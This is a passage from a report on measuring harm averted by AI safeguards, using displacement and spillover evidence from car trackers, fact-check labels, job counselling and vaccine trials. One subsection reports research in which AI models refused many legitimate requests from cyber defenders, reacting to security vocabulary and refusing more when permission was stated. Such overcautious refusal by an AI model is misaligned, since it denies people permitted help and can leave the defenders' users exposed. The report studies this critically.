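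Service A then introduces the safeguard. All its high-risk users dislike the safeguard and move to service B, where their risk stays at 9 per 1,000. Service A now has 600,000 users and 300 cases, a rate of 0.5 per 1,000. Service B has 400,000 users and 300 + 900 = 1,200 cases, a rate of 3 per 1,000. The risk difference is 2.5 per 1,000, so a direct count gives 600,000 × 2.5/1,000 = 1,500 cases averted. But total cases across both services fell only from 1,800 to 1,500, so the safeguard averted 300 cases, one-fifth of the direct count.

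Nobody's risk went up here, unlike in the simulated epidemics, where negative indirect effects left unvaccinated people worse off. The rate on service B tripled only because different people now use it. The safeguard lowered the risk of each of the 600,000 people who have it by 0.5 per 1,000, so the true number of directly averted cases is 300, the same as the total. The figure of 1,500 is a bad estimate of the direct count because it assumes that, without the safeguard, users of service A would have been harmed at the same rate as the current users of service B.

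Some natural ways of improving the estimate do not help.

| Calculation | Cases averted |
|---|---|
| Compare the two services after the launch | 1,500 |
| Compare service A before and after the launch | 1,200 |
| Subtract the change on service B from the change on service A, using whoever is there at the time | 2,186 |
| Sort people by the service they used before the launch, and compare the two groups after it | −500 |
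| Sort people the same way, and compare the change in the two groups | 300 |

The third calculation is a difference-in-differences, a standard method for evaluating policies that is meant to remove the effect of anything that affects both services, such as a general rise in fraud. Here it produces more averted cases than the 1,800 that would have occurred without the safeguard, because it counts the departure of the high-risk users twice, once as an improvement on A and once as a deterioration on B. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (2023) offers a test for this kind of problem. It compares an estimate that allows the mix of people to change with a more precise one that assumes a constant mix, and a large gap between them is a warning. But the test relies on the characteristics that researchers recorded, so it cannot detect that high-risk users have moved if nothing in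 the data distinguishes them from ordinary users.

Sorting can also hide a benefit. Suppose the high-risk users had started on service B and moved to A because they wanted the safeguard, which halved their risk too. Service A would have 750 cases among 700,000 users, and service B would have 300 among 300,000. The rate would be slightly higher on A, so a direct count would attribute 50 extra cases to the safeguard, although it averted 750.

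### Fixing the groups and following the leavers

The last row of the table is right because it keeps each person in one group. The 700,000 people who used service A before the launch had 1,500 cases. After the launch they had 1,200, with 300 among those who stayed and 900 among those who left. The original users of service B had 300 cases before the launch and 300 after.

This calculation needs a list of users from before the safeguard could affect who was on it, which may mean before launch. If the company announces an age check in March and introduces it in June, some teenagers will have left by May, and a list drawn up in June will miss them. The analyst also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for people who use both services, such as assigning them to the one they used most in the previous quarter.

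The fourth row shows that the list alone is not enough. Service A had more high-risk users from the start, so its former and present users still have a higher rate of harm than the original users of service B. The analyst therefore also needs each group's rate before the launch, and must assume that the two rates would have changed by the same amount without the launch. If a lottery decides who gets the safeguard, the two groups start out alike on average, so the earlier rates matter less.

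The hardest requirement to meet is knowing what happened to people after they left. Three-quarters of the remaining cases among service A's original users happened on service B, and service A's own records contain none of them. An analyst could look for these cases in records that do not depend on the service, such as fraud reports to banks or hospital admissions, but would have to match the records to individual users. Surveying the same people every few months would avoid the matching, but the analyst would need a very large panel to measure a harm that affects a few people in a thousand. Both methods raise privacy problems, and a rival company has little reason to share its data.

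### Comparing people by what they would do either way

Excluding everyone who left does not solve the problem. *Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection* (Rathnayake, Negi and colleagues, 2024) examines studies that lose participants between the first measurement and the second. In one of its cases, a company lets some employees work from home. Some people would stay with this option but quit without it, so the two groups end up with different mixes of employees. In a simulation where the average effect of a treatment was 2.85, comparing only the people measured both times gave 4.43, or 55% too high, even though the treatment was unrelated to people's underlying tendency to drop out. The error disappears if dropping out is also unrelated to the outcome, but the two are clearly related when high-risk users leave because of a safeguard.

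In 2002, the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a better way to form the groups, called principal stratification. It classifies people by what they would do both with and without the safeguard.

| Group | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay either way | On service A | On service A | 600,000 ordinary users |
| Would leave because of it | On service A | Elsewhere | 100,000 high-risk users |
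| Would join because of it | Elsewhere | On service A | Nobody |
| Would stay away either way | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | 300,000 users of service B |

The safeguard affects whether a person stays on service A, but it does not affect the pair of answers describing what that person would do with the safeguard and without it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that researchers can therefore treat the pair like a characteristic that people had before the treatment, such as their age. Researchers can then compare outcomes with and without the safeguard among people who have the same pair of answers. Among the 600,000 people who would stay either way, cases fall from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000, a reduction of 300 cases.

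Vaccine researchers use the same idea to study whether a vaccine makes an infection milder. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people who caught the disease is misleading, because those who catch it despite the vaccine may be frailer. According to *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016), the relevant effect is the one on people who would have caught it with or without the vaccine.

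The drawback is that nobody can observe whether the same person would stay both with and without the safeguard. A user who stays on service A after the launch might have stayed anyway or might have stayed because of the safeguard. Rathnayake and colleagues work out the size of these groups from the share of earlier users who remain. Suppose 90% of users remain on the service without the safeguard and 80% remain with it. If the safeguard only drives people away, exactly 80% would stay either way. If it drives some away and keeps others who would have left, the share who would stay either way is between 70% and 80%.

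This step requires data on who was a user beforehand and what share of those users remained, separately for people with and without the safeguard. Researchers must also assume that the people who got the safeguard were as likely to leave as the others would have been if they had got it too. In the home-working case, this is doubtful if managers give permission to the employees they think are about to quit. Researchers can partly check the assumption by comparing how many people left each group in an earlier period, before anyone had the treatment.

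Some statisticians object to the whole approach. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* points out that it gives an effect for an unknown part of the population, which may be small or may not exist, and that estimating this effect requires assumptions no experiment could refute. The approach also becomes unworkable when people can do more than stay or leave. *An application of principal stratification to control for institutionalization at follow-up* (2008) applied it to young people treated for drug use, some of whom were in institutions when researchers next interviewed them. The number of groups grew so quickly with the number of possible values for institutionalisation that the paper doubts many studies could use the method. The same problem could arise with chatbot users, since many would keep their account and take only some requests elsewhere.

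A more basic limitation is that the effect on people who would stay either way may not equal the total harm averted. The two are equal in the example only because moving did not change anybody's risk. Suppose service B was worse for the high-risk users than service A had been, and their rate rose from 9 to 12 per 1,000. That would cause 300 extra cases and cancel the whole benefit, but the correct estimate for the stayers would still be 300 cases averted.

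### Reporting a range when nobody can find the leavers

If a company cannot trace the people who left, it can still calculate the highest and lowest effects that fit its data. Rathnayake and colleagues do this by trimming. They know what share of the comparison group would have stayed either way, but not which people. So they first assume these are the people with the best outcomes, then the people with the worst, and report both results. In their simulation, where the true effect on the stayers was 5, the range was 3.7 to 5.2 when they assumed treatment could make people stay but not leave, and 3.3 to 5.5 without that assumption.

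The ranges are much less useful for a rare harm. Suppose service A gives the safeguard to a random half of its original 700,000 users. The 350,000 people without it have 750 cases. In the other half, 50,000 high-risk users leave and the remaining 300,000 have 150 cases. The company can tell that 50,000 of the people without the safeguard would also have left if they had got it, but it doesn't know which ones. If those 50,000 had all 750 cases, the other 300,000 had none, and the safeguard caused 150. If those 50,000 had none, the safeguard averted 600. The true figure is 150 averted, but the company can't tell from a range of −150 to 600 whether the safeguard helped.

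The range is wide because the leavers far outnumber the cases, so anywhere from none to all of the cases could have occurred among them. The data alone would show a benefit only if fewer than 600 people, or about 0.17% of the group, had left. Assuming that leavers are at least as much at risk as stayers lowers the top of the range to 493 but leaves the bottom unchanged.

Information from before the launch helps more. Rathnayake and colleagues also calculate ranges separately for people with different characteristics, then combine them. If service A could identify its high-risk users from their earlier activity, it would see that no ordinary users left and could calculate the effect on ordinary users exactly. Surveying some of the leavers would also help, and would capture any change in their risk after they moved. Suppose the company surveys 2,800 of the 50,000 leavers and finds 25 cases.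 If the leavers who answer are typical of those who don't, the rate among leavers is roughly 6 to 13 per 1,000, and the total effect in the trial is between 300 cases averted and 50 caused. That range is less than half as wide as before.

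## Do safeguards raise or lower harm among people they do not cover?

Nobody seems to have measured whether any AI safeguard in everyday use makes the people it does not cover safer or less safe. The closest evidence comes from studies of car theft and experiments with labels. A car tracker protected cars without it in the United States but led to more theft of some cars without it in Mexico, probably because only the Mexican thieves could tell which cars had it. In some experiments, labeling some content made people more likely to believe false content that had no label.

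### Why one car tracker had opposite effects

Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If somebody steals the car, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. American cars with Lojack carry no sticker, so thieves cannot tell them from other cars.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied car theft in places where Lojack, a hidden car tracker, was on sale. Because thieves can't see the tracker, a car with Lojack is as likely to attract a thief as the car parked beside it. R₀ and R₁ are therefore equal, and the number of thefts directly averted is zero. Yet Lojack's arrival was associated with a sharp fall in car theft in central cities and a smaller fall in the rest of the state.

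*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates that every three trackers in central cities prevent one car theft a year. By this estimate, in a city with 300,000 cars, 2% of them with trackers, the 6,000 trackers would prevent 2,000 thefts a year. Since thieves choose cars without knowing which ones have trackers, only about 40 of those thefts would have been of cars with trackers.

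Police recover 95% of stolen cars with Lojack trackers, compared with about 60% of all stolen cars, and the average loss per theft is about $1,000 instead of $4,000. But Ayres and Levitt estimate that owners receive less than a tenth of the trackers' total benefit, which gives them too little reason to buy one.

After Lojack arrived, the rate of car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark, and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other causes may explain part of these falls, but a general improvement in policing is a less likely explanation because Lojack reached different places in different years and the rates of other crimes hardly changed. The steady rates of other crimes also suggest that car thieves did not simply turn to burglary.

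In Mexico, by contrast, Ford installed the same device free of charge in certain new models sold in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) uses insurers' records from 1999 to 2004 to track thefts of both protected and unprotected cars. The risk of theft fell by 48% for protected cars, which meant 119 fewer thefts a year. But in states without Lojack, thefts of the same models rose by 22 a year. Displacement, meaning harm that moves to people, places or services a measure does not cover, therefore cancelled 18% of the reduction.

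Thefts of other models did not clearly increase. Gonzalez-Navarro takes this as a sign that many thieves were supplying a market for parts, where another make of car is a poor substitute.

The programme had also changed the risk for cars in the other states, so they could not serve as an unaffected comparison group. Gonzalez-Navarro instead compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for local trends. This works only if nothing else changed the risk of theft when Lojack arrived. An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), concluded that thefts elsewhere replaced most of the averted thefts. The later figure of 18% is better, but such a large revision suggests that the size of the displacement is much less certain than its direction.

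The draft also contains a simple model of why the two countries differ. A thief steals a car if

B × (1 − P) − J × P ≥ C,

where B is what a buyer pays for the stolen car, P is the chance that the theft fails, J is the cost to the thief of going to prison, and C is the cost of carrying out the theft.

Suppose B is $1,000, J is $10,000, and P is 5% for an ordinary car and 50% for one with a tracker. The left-hand side, the thief's expected gain, is then $450 for an ordinary car. If 2% of cars have hidden trackers, the chance of failure rises to 5.9% for every car, and the expected gain falls to $351. A thief whose costs are $400 stops stealing cars. If the same 2% of cars have *visible* trackers, the thief avoids those and can still expect $450 from any of the others.

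Visible burglar alarms raise the same concern. *Alarming Behavior*, a dissertation on crime displacement, compares the burglary risk of homes without alarms when some other homes have them with the risk when none do. The difference is the same indirect effect as in the vaccine studies, but with the opposite sign. The dissertation finds that alarms can divert burglars to other homes, but concludes that their overall effect on society is probably still positive.

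If AI misuse works like car theft, a safeguard should protect uncovered people most when offenders cannot tell where it applies. An offender can easily detect a refusal and try another service. Monitoring that may later lead to a closed account or a police report is harder to detect in advance, so it might also deter offenders on services that have no monitoring. Both predictions are inferences from car theft, and neither seems to have been tested.

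### How crime researchers measure displacement

A common measure in crime research is the weighted displacement quotient. It compares crimes before and after a measure in three areas: the target area (T), a nearby buffer area where displaced crime would probably go (D), and a comparison area that the measure does not affect (C). With 1 for before and 2 for after, the formula in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* is

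WDQ = (D₂/C₂ − D₁/C₁) / (T₂/C₂ − T₁/C₁).

Suppose crimes fall from 200 to 90 in the target area, rise from 100 to 108 in the buffer area and fall from 500 to 450 in the comparison area. Judging by the 10% fall in the comparison area, there would have been 180 crimes in the target area and 90 in the buffer area without the measure. The measure therefore prevented 90 crimes in the target area and added 18 in the buffer area, so it prevented 72 in total. The weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) is −18/90 = −0.2. In general, the total prevented is the number prevented in the target area multiplied by (1 + WDQ).

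The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* explains how to read the result. Crime researchers use "diffusion" for what this report calls protective spillover, a fall in harm where the measure does not apply.

| Quotient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | The buffer area benefited more than the target area |
| Between 0 and 1 | The buffer area also benefited, but less |
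| 0 | No effect on the buffer area |
| Between −1 and 0 | Some crime moved, but total crime still fell |
| Below −1 | The increase in the buffer area was larger than the fall in the target area |

By the same arithmetic, the Mexican figures give −22/119, or about −0.18.

The quotient is misleading if the measure failed in the target area. Suppose crimes rise from 200 to 220 there and from 100 to 120 in the buffer area, with no change in the comparison area. The quotient is then +1, which looks like a large protective spillover, even though crime rose in both areas. For this reason, *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, which introduced the quotient, attributes displacement to a measure only if crime fell in the target area.

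The quotient is also based on where cases occur rather than on whose risk changes. In the earlier example of two chatbot services, cases fell by 1,200 on service A and rose by 900 on service B because high-risk users had moved. The quotient is −0.75 and the total of 300 averted cases is right, but the indirect effect was zero because nobody's risk had gone up. A negative quotient can therefore mean that a safeguard made uncovered people less safe, or just that high-risk people moved elsewhere.

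Studies of policing have found that targeting one area usually displaces only some of the crime, if any, and that nearby areas benefit about as often as they suffer. This is some reason to doubt that AI safeguards merely move harm elsewhere. But those studies mostly cover areas close to the target, and displacement may be easier with AI, because switching chatbots takes a minute while a burglar has to travel to an unfamiliar street and find a suitable house.

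The buffer area is also harder to choose for an AI service, because users might go to a competitor, a foreign website or a model on their own computer. If the analyst counts only half of the displaced harm, a true quotient of −0.4 will look like −0.2.

### What happened after AI services added restrictions

A Chinese rule that took effect on 15 July 2026 bans AI services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that two large chatbots, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, ended their companion features that day. Alibaba closed Qwen's feature at once, while ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to transfer their AI characters to Maoxiang, another of its apps.

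One user had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a character based on her ex-boyfriend. She transferred it to Maoxiang and also paid to create a new version on another platform, but said that neither felt the same. Her case shows that people can move after a restriction but may find the replacement less appealing. The article gives no count of how many people moved, and the latest figure for the number of characters on Doubao, over 8 million, dates from May 2024.

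The effect on harm is even less clear. The same woman described her chatting as an addiction that kept her attached to the past, but she felt a wave of grief at the closure. Another user, who had chatted for more than five hours a day, said the character she talked to had pulled her out of self-doubt. People who stopped without much trouble are less likely to appear in an article about grief, so we cannot tell from these accounts whether the rule helped users on average.

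Other restrictions could also have moved people elsewhere. Character.AI's limits for minors may have sent some teenagers to companion apps without an age limit. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, people there could still use other chatbots or try to get around the block. After Grok limited its image editing in early 2026, people who wanted to make abusive images could turn to other software. Counts of visits or downloads could show where users went, but only data on harm across all the services could show whether total harm fell.

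Attackers can also turn to open models, which people can run outside the developer's service and its filters. An attack with an open model does not show that a filter drove the attacker there, because open models may also be cheaper or more convenient. The attack counts as displacement only if the attacker would have used the filtered service had it not been filtered.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to open models may push their use into places where nobody can supervise it. The evidence includes a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Gomes also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips before American authorities broke it up.

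Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but not how much the restrictions achieved. Suppose a company's ban cuts the share of employees who use a tool from 60% to 10%. The company would still count among the 69% because it would still find employees using the tool. To measure displacement, researchers would need to know how many people used each tool before and after the ban. Gomes expects restrictions to push less activity out of sight if people also have monitored alternatives, but favours leaving models open and building safeguards into the hardware that runs them. The survey tests neither idea.

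Displacement can also make harm harder to see. Bengio and colleagues note growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, some of it from AI companies' security analyses. A company can examine requests to its own service, but it normally cannot see what people do with a downloaded model. If attackers switch from the service to a downloaded model, the company's records will show less misuse even if the number of attacks stays the same.

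### When a safeguard refuses people who protect others

A safeguard can also harm people it does not cover by refusing to help someone who protects them, even if it does not move any offenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 real requests, all from defenders, in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary of the research, gives an overall outright refusal rate of 12.2%.

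| Defensive task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Reading activity logs | 0% |

Models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. When defenders said they had permission, the models refused more often. Campbell concludes that the models reacted to vocabulary more than to intent.

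The students are covered users, but the victims of a real attack would include customers and patients whose data is on the system. Some of them may never have used AI. If the analyst counts offences by possible offenders, as described earlier for fraud and intrusion, the direct count includes attacks that a refusal stopped but leaves out attacks that succeeded because a defender did not get help.

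Suppose a filter stops 100 attacks, and defenders send 10,000 requests to the same service. If the filter refuses 12.2% of those requests, it refuses 1,220. If one in every 12 refusals lets through an attack that would otherwise have failed, about 102 extra attacks succeed, which cancels the filter's benefit. If the rate is one in 1,000, only about one extra attack succeeds.

Nobody knows how much harm refusals cause, because the research measured refusals and not the damage that followed. A student can reword the request, ask another model or do the work by hand, so most refusals may only delay the work. But delays matter during an attack, and *Defensive Refusal Bias* warns that automated defensive agents cannot rephrase or retry.

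Campbell writes that attackers "face no equivalent constraints". That is true of attackers who use models without safeguards, but those who use the same services as defenders can also run into refusals. A filter's net effect therefore depends on how many attackers switch to unfiltered models. If all of them have switched, the filter stops no attacks and can only hinder defenders.

### Do labels make unlabelled content more believable?

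Fact-checkers cannot check everything, so warning labels will appear on only some false stories. A reader who sees a story without a warning may assume somebody has checked it. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) named this effect and tested it in two experiments.

The first experiment involved 5,271 Americans, who each rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One randomly chosen group saw a notice on six of the false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed them. The other group saw no warnings. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them, but the warning group rated headlines without warnings, both true and false, as more accurate than the other group did.

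In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing on social media, and the warning was a more noticeable label, the word "FALSE". The same pattern appeared. In another group, some true headlines also carried the label "TRUE", and the effect on unlabelled headlines disappeared and even slightly reversed. Many people who saw only warnings said they thought the unlabelled headlines had passed a check. Far fewer said this when both labels were used, which supports the proposed explanation.

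Pennycook and colleagues also showed that the effect does not require careless thinking. In a simplified version of their model, a reader thinks a share p of headlines is true and that fact-checkers have found and labelled a share k of the false ones, without making mistakes. The probability that an unlabelled headline is true is then

p / [p + (1 − p) × (1 − k)].

If p and k are both 50%, an unlabelled headline has a 67% chance of being true, up from 50% without any labels. Readers are right to trust unlabelled headlines more, because half of the false ones now carry a warning. But they also trust the remaining false headlines more. If fact-checkers label true headlines just as often, a missing label carries no information and the probability returns to 50%.

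The benefit of warnings depends heavily on whether readers know how few headlines get checked. Suppose readers still think fact-checkers label half of all false headlines, but only 5% are labelled. Belief falls by 50 points for the labelled 5% and rises by 17 points for the other 95%, so average belief in false headlines rises by about 13 points. If readers knew the true share, their belief in unlabelled headlines would rise by only about one point, and average belief in false headlines would fall slightly.

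These figures overstate the effect on real readers, because the model assumes that a warning stops all belief in a headline. Both experiments recruited people through an online job site and asked for ratings or intentions, so they do not show what happens on a social network over months. But together they are good evidence that incomplete fact-checking *can* make unlabelled falsehoods more believable.

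### What changes when the label says "AI-generated"

Readers may treat an AI label as a judgment about truth, even though it isn't one. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this in a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Participants judged claims illustrated with AI-made or human-made images. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw labels that were occasionally wrong.

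| Post | Accuracy with labels in use, compared with no labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-made image | Higher |
| True claim, AI-made image | Lower |
| False claim, human-made image | Lower |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear difference |

The third row shows the harmful indirect effect, which presumably arises because ordinary photographs carry no AI label. The benefit in the first row was also small. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI-made images 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it was not.

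Höltervennhoff and colleagues combined the gains and losses by calculating how well each person could tell true claims from false ones. The measure is d′ = z(H) − z(FA), where H is the share of true claims the person calls true, FA is the share of false claims the person calls true, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A score of zero means the person cannot tell true claims from false ones. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone with no general tendency to answer "true" or "false", these scores correspond to roughly 59% and 58% correct answers.

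The overall decline is therefore tiny and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The increase in mistakes about false claims with human-made images is better supported (p = 0.002). But the totals depend on the mix of posts, and the survey included equal numbers of all four kinds. A social network with many more AI-made fakes than misleading photographs might still benefit from labels.

Other research finds that AI labels have limited effects beyond the content they mark. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered their rating of the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and reduced their interest in the policy. It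 did not change their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation online.

This is evidence that a single label does not make people suspicious of everything they read. It does not contradict the findings on unlabelled photographs. Each participant read only one article, so nobody saw an unlabelled article next to a labelled one, and the implied truth effect could not appear. The survey also took place in mid-2024, when 53% of those asked about generative AI had heard little or nothing about it or were unsure, so people may react differently now.

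*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an earlier experiment in which people trusted an Airbnb profile less when they thought AI had written it, but only if they believed they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. The number of labels a person sees may therefore matter as much as the wording of each one.

Warnings can also have the opposite effect and make readers doubt unlabelled content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research in which measures against misinformation made people more suspicious of *authentic* information. If labels make readers more cautious in general, readers may be less likely to believe both unlabelled falsehoods and accurate news. An analyst who counts only false beliefs would record a protective spillover and miss the loss of true beliefs.

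Labeling ordinary photographs "human-made" might not solve the problem the way "TRUE" labels did for headlines. A "TRUE" label means that somebody has checked the claim, whereas a "human-made" label could make a misleading photograph look even more trustworthy, because the photograph is real and only the claim beside it is false.

### Which effects on uncovered people are known?

The direction of the indirect effect is reasonably well established for hidden car trackers and for incomplete fact-checking warnings in experiments. For AI safeguards, the best evidence concerns image labels and comes mainly from one survey.

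| Measure | Effect on people or content it does not cover | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden car trackers | Less theft | Known for the American cities studied |
| Car trackers that thieves can identify | More theft of the same models elsewhere | Direction measured in Mexico, size uncertain |
| Warnings on some false headlines | People believe unlabelled false headlines more | Known in experiments, size on real platforms unmeasured |
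| AI labels on images | People believe false claims with human-made images more | Found in one survey |
| AI labels in general | More trust in unlabelled content, more suspicion of it, or no change | Disputed |
| Refusals and misuse filters | Offenders may move or give up, and defenders may lose help | Refusals of defenders measured, effect on harm unmeasured |
| Age limits and limits on AI companions | Users may move to other services or stop | Anecdotes of movement, effect on harm unmeasured |

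For refusals, misuse filters, age limits and limits on AI companions, a company therefore has no good basis for calling its direct count a minimum. The total averted harm could be higher or lower than that count, and nobody yet has the data to tell which.

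## Which studies could measure the total, and not only the direct part?

A study can measure total averted harm by comparing whole populations with different levels of coverage, preferably assigned by lottery. Two large trials did this, one of job counselling in France and one of a typhoid vaccine in Kolkata, and they found indirect effects in opposite directions. The same designs could in principle work for a chatbot safeguard, but serious harm is so rare and crosses borders so easily that very few organisations could run a large enough trial.

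### Why an ordinary trial misses the indirect part

If a company switches on a safeguard for a random half of its users, the two halves are comparable, but both are observed at 50% coverage. The trial measures R₀(50%) and R₁(50%), the risks to unprotected and protected people at that coverage. It cannot measure R₀(0), the risk when nobody has the safeguard, because coverage is never zero during the trial. If the safeguard pushes offenders towards the unprotected half, the control group suffers more harm, which makes the safeguard look more effective.

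Labour economists know this problem well. *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites, in multi-site randomized experiments with few units* (2024) reanalyses a French trial in which 216 employment offices assigned 43,977 job seekers by lottery to three groups. Two of the groups got intensive counselling. People in all three were looking for work in the same towns, so a counselled person may have taken a job that an uncounselled one would have got. The paper calls its results "partial-equilibrium effects" because they don't account for this displacement.

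Without a lottery, comparing treated and untreated people may not even measure the direct part. *Causal Identification under Interference* (Owusu and Avila Márquez, 2026) proves that the standard formulas give an average direct effect plus a bias, which disappears if each person's treatment is independent of everyone else's. In a simulation based on Italian data about temporary work agencies, the true direct effect on the chance of a permanent job was 0.18. The bias was zero when people signed up independently, 0.012 when whole postcodes signed up together and 0.158 when a strong regional shock affected everyone at once. Chatbot users also adopt products together, through schools, employers and friends.

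### Two lotteries: job counselling in France

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-stage trial like the one Hudgens and Halloran had imagined, in 235 French labour markets (*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, 2012). They sorted the markets into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned each market a different share of eligible job seekers to be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose which job seekers would get the offer.

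Eligible people were under 30, had at least two years of higher education and had been struggling to find work for six months or more. Private agencies gave each client a personal adviser, and earned three-quarters of their fee only if the client found a job lasting at least six months and stayed in work. The results below show outcomes eight months after the lottery for people who had no job at the start.

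| Comparison | Fixed-term contract of six months or more | Any stable job |
|---|---|---|
| Offered help, compared with others in the same areas | +2.3 points | +2.5 points |
| Not offered help, compared with people in areas without the programme | −1.3 points (not significant) | −2.1 points (significant only at the 10% level) |
| Offered help, compared with people in areas without the programme | +1.0 point (not significant) | +0.4 points (not significant) |

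An ordinary trial would have produced only the first row. In an area with 1,000 eligible job seekers, half of whom get the offer, the direct count is 500 × 2.5% = 12.5 extra stable jobs. The total adds the indirect effect of −2.1 points on all 1,000 people, which gives 12.5 − 21 = −8.5. The −2.1 estimate is imprecise and averages over three levels of coverage, so this result doesn't establish that counselling destroyed eight or nine jobs. But the direct count was plainly not a safe minimum, and Crépon and colleagues judge the net number of jobs created to be negligible compared with the cost.

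The researchers think counselling moves some people up the queue for jobs. If vacancies are limited, displacement should be worst where jobs are scarce and where counselled people make up much of the competition. The data fit both predictions. Displacement was significant in depressed areas during the recession, where unemployment averaged 11.0%, and absent elsewhere, where it averaged 8.2%. It also tended to be stronger for people competing mainly with other graduates. However, displacement appeared among men but not women, and the researchers have no solid explanation for that. The gains from counselling were also temporary and had disappeared by the later surveys.

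Even this trial could not show that displacement grew with coverage. Of those offered help, 35% took it up, and eligible people made up 19% of young job seekers on average. Raising the share of eligible people offered help from 25% to 75% therefore raised the share of all young job seekers with an offer by only 9.5 points. The trial may also have missed some displacement, because nobody surveyed ineligible job seekers. A chatbot trial could fail in the same way if it varied coverage on one service while most people in the area used others.

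Displacement is not inevitable. A Rwandan trial described in *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness of a USAID Workforce* (2020) also varied coverage and found no significant spillover in 60 tests. The paper suggests that the programmes changed employment too little to displace anyone, and notes that the trial could not study effects between villages.

### Whole neighbourhoods: typhoid in Kolkata

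In Kolkata, the indirect effect was beneficial. *Re-evaluating herd protection by Vi typhoid vaccine in a cluster randomized trial* (Ali, Sur and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed a trial that divided a slum of about 62,000 people into 80 clusters. Researchers randomly assigned 40 clusters to receive the Vi typhoid vaccine and the other 40 to receive a hepatitis A vaccine. About 60% of residents in each group accepted the injection. The researchers then counted typhoid cases among all residents, vaccinated or not, for two years.

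| Residents | Typhoid clusters: cases | Rate per 1,000 person-years | Hepatitis clusters: cases | Rate per 1,000 person-years | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the vaccine on offer | 34 | 0.93 | 96 | 2.65 | 61% (41 to 75) |
| Took no vaccine | 16 | 0.70 | 31 | 1.28 | 44% (2 to 69) |
| Everyone | 50 | 0.84 | 127 | 2.10 | 57% (37 to 71) |

Residents in the trial chose whether to be vaccinated instead of being assigned by a second lottery, and those who came forward were at higher risk of typhoid to begin with. In the hepatitis clusters, people who accepted an injection had twice the typhoid rate of those who did not, although the hepatitis vaccine has no effect on typhoid. This difference in risk makes a simple count of directly averted cases misleading. In the typhoid clusters, vaccinated people had more typhoid than unvaccinated people, 0.93 against 0.70 cases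 per 1,000 people per year. Multiplying that difference by the 18,869 people vaccinated, over two years, would suggest that the vaccine caused about nine cases.

The total does not have this problem. At the rate in the hepatitis clusters, the typhoid clusters would have had about 125 cases instead of 50, so the programme averted about 75. The 95% interval for overall protection gives a range of roughly 46 to 89.

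Splitting those 75 cases into direct and indirect parts requires an assumption. If living among vaccinated neighbours cut the risk of vaccinated people by the same 44% as that of unvaccinated people, about 54 of the vaccinated would have fallen ill without their own dose. Since 34 did fall ill, the direct count is about 20. But the interval for the 44% runs from 2% to 69%, which puts the direct count anywhere between 60 and −4, so the total is, unusually, better known than the direct part.

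The clusters bordered one another, so people could catch typhoid from outside their own cluster, which would make the vaccine look less protective. Ali and colleagues checked this by analysing only the quarter of households farthest from each cluster's edge. Estimated total protection rose from 61% to 82%, but estimated indirect protection fell from 44% to −14%, a figure based on only ten cases. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals overlap and that there is no real statistical basis for comparing the two analyses. Infections from outside plausibly made the vaccine look less protective, but the trial is too small to confirm this.

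For a chatbot safeguard, each group would have to include both the people who cause the harm and the people who suffer it. That is conceivable for sexual deepfakes of classmates, since offender and victim often attend the same school. A company could assign towns different levels of safeguard coverage and count incidents among all pupils, including those who never use its chatbot. Such a trial would not work for online fraud, where the offender may be on another continent. No company seems to have published a trial of this kind.

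### What one worldwide lottery can show

Unlike Hudgens and Halloran, Hu and colleagues define the indirect effect at a single level of coverage. Let each of n people get the safeguard with probability π, independently of everyone else. Write Yⱼ(wᵢ = 1) for person j's outcome if person i gets the safeguard, and E for the average over all possible results of the lottery. Then

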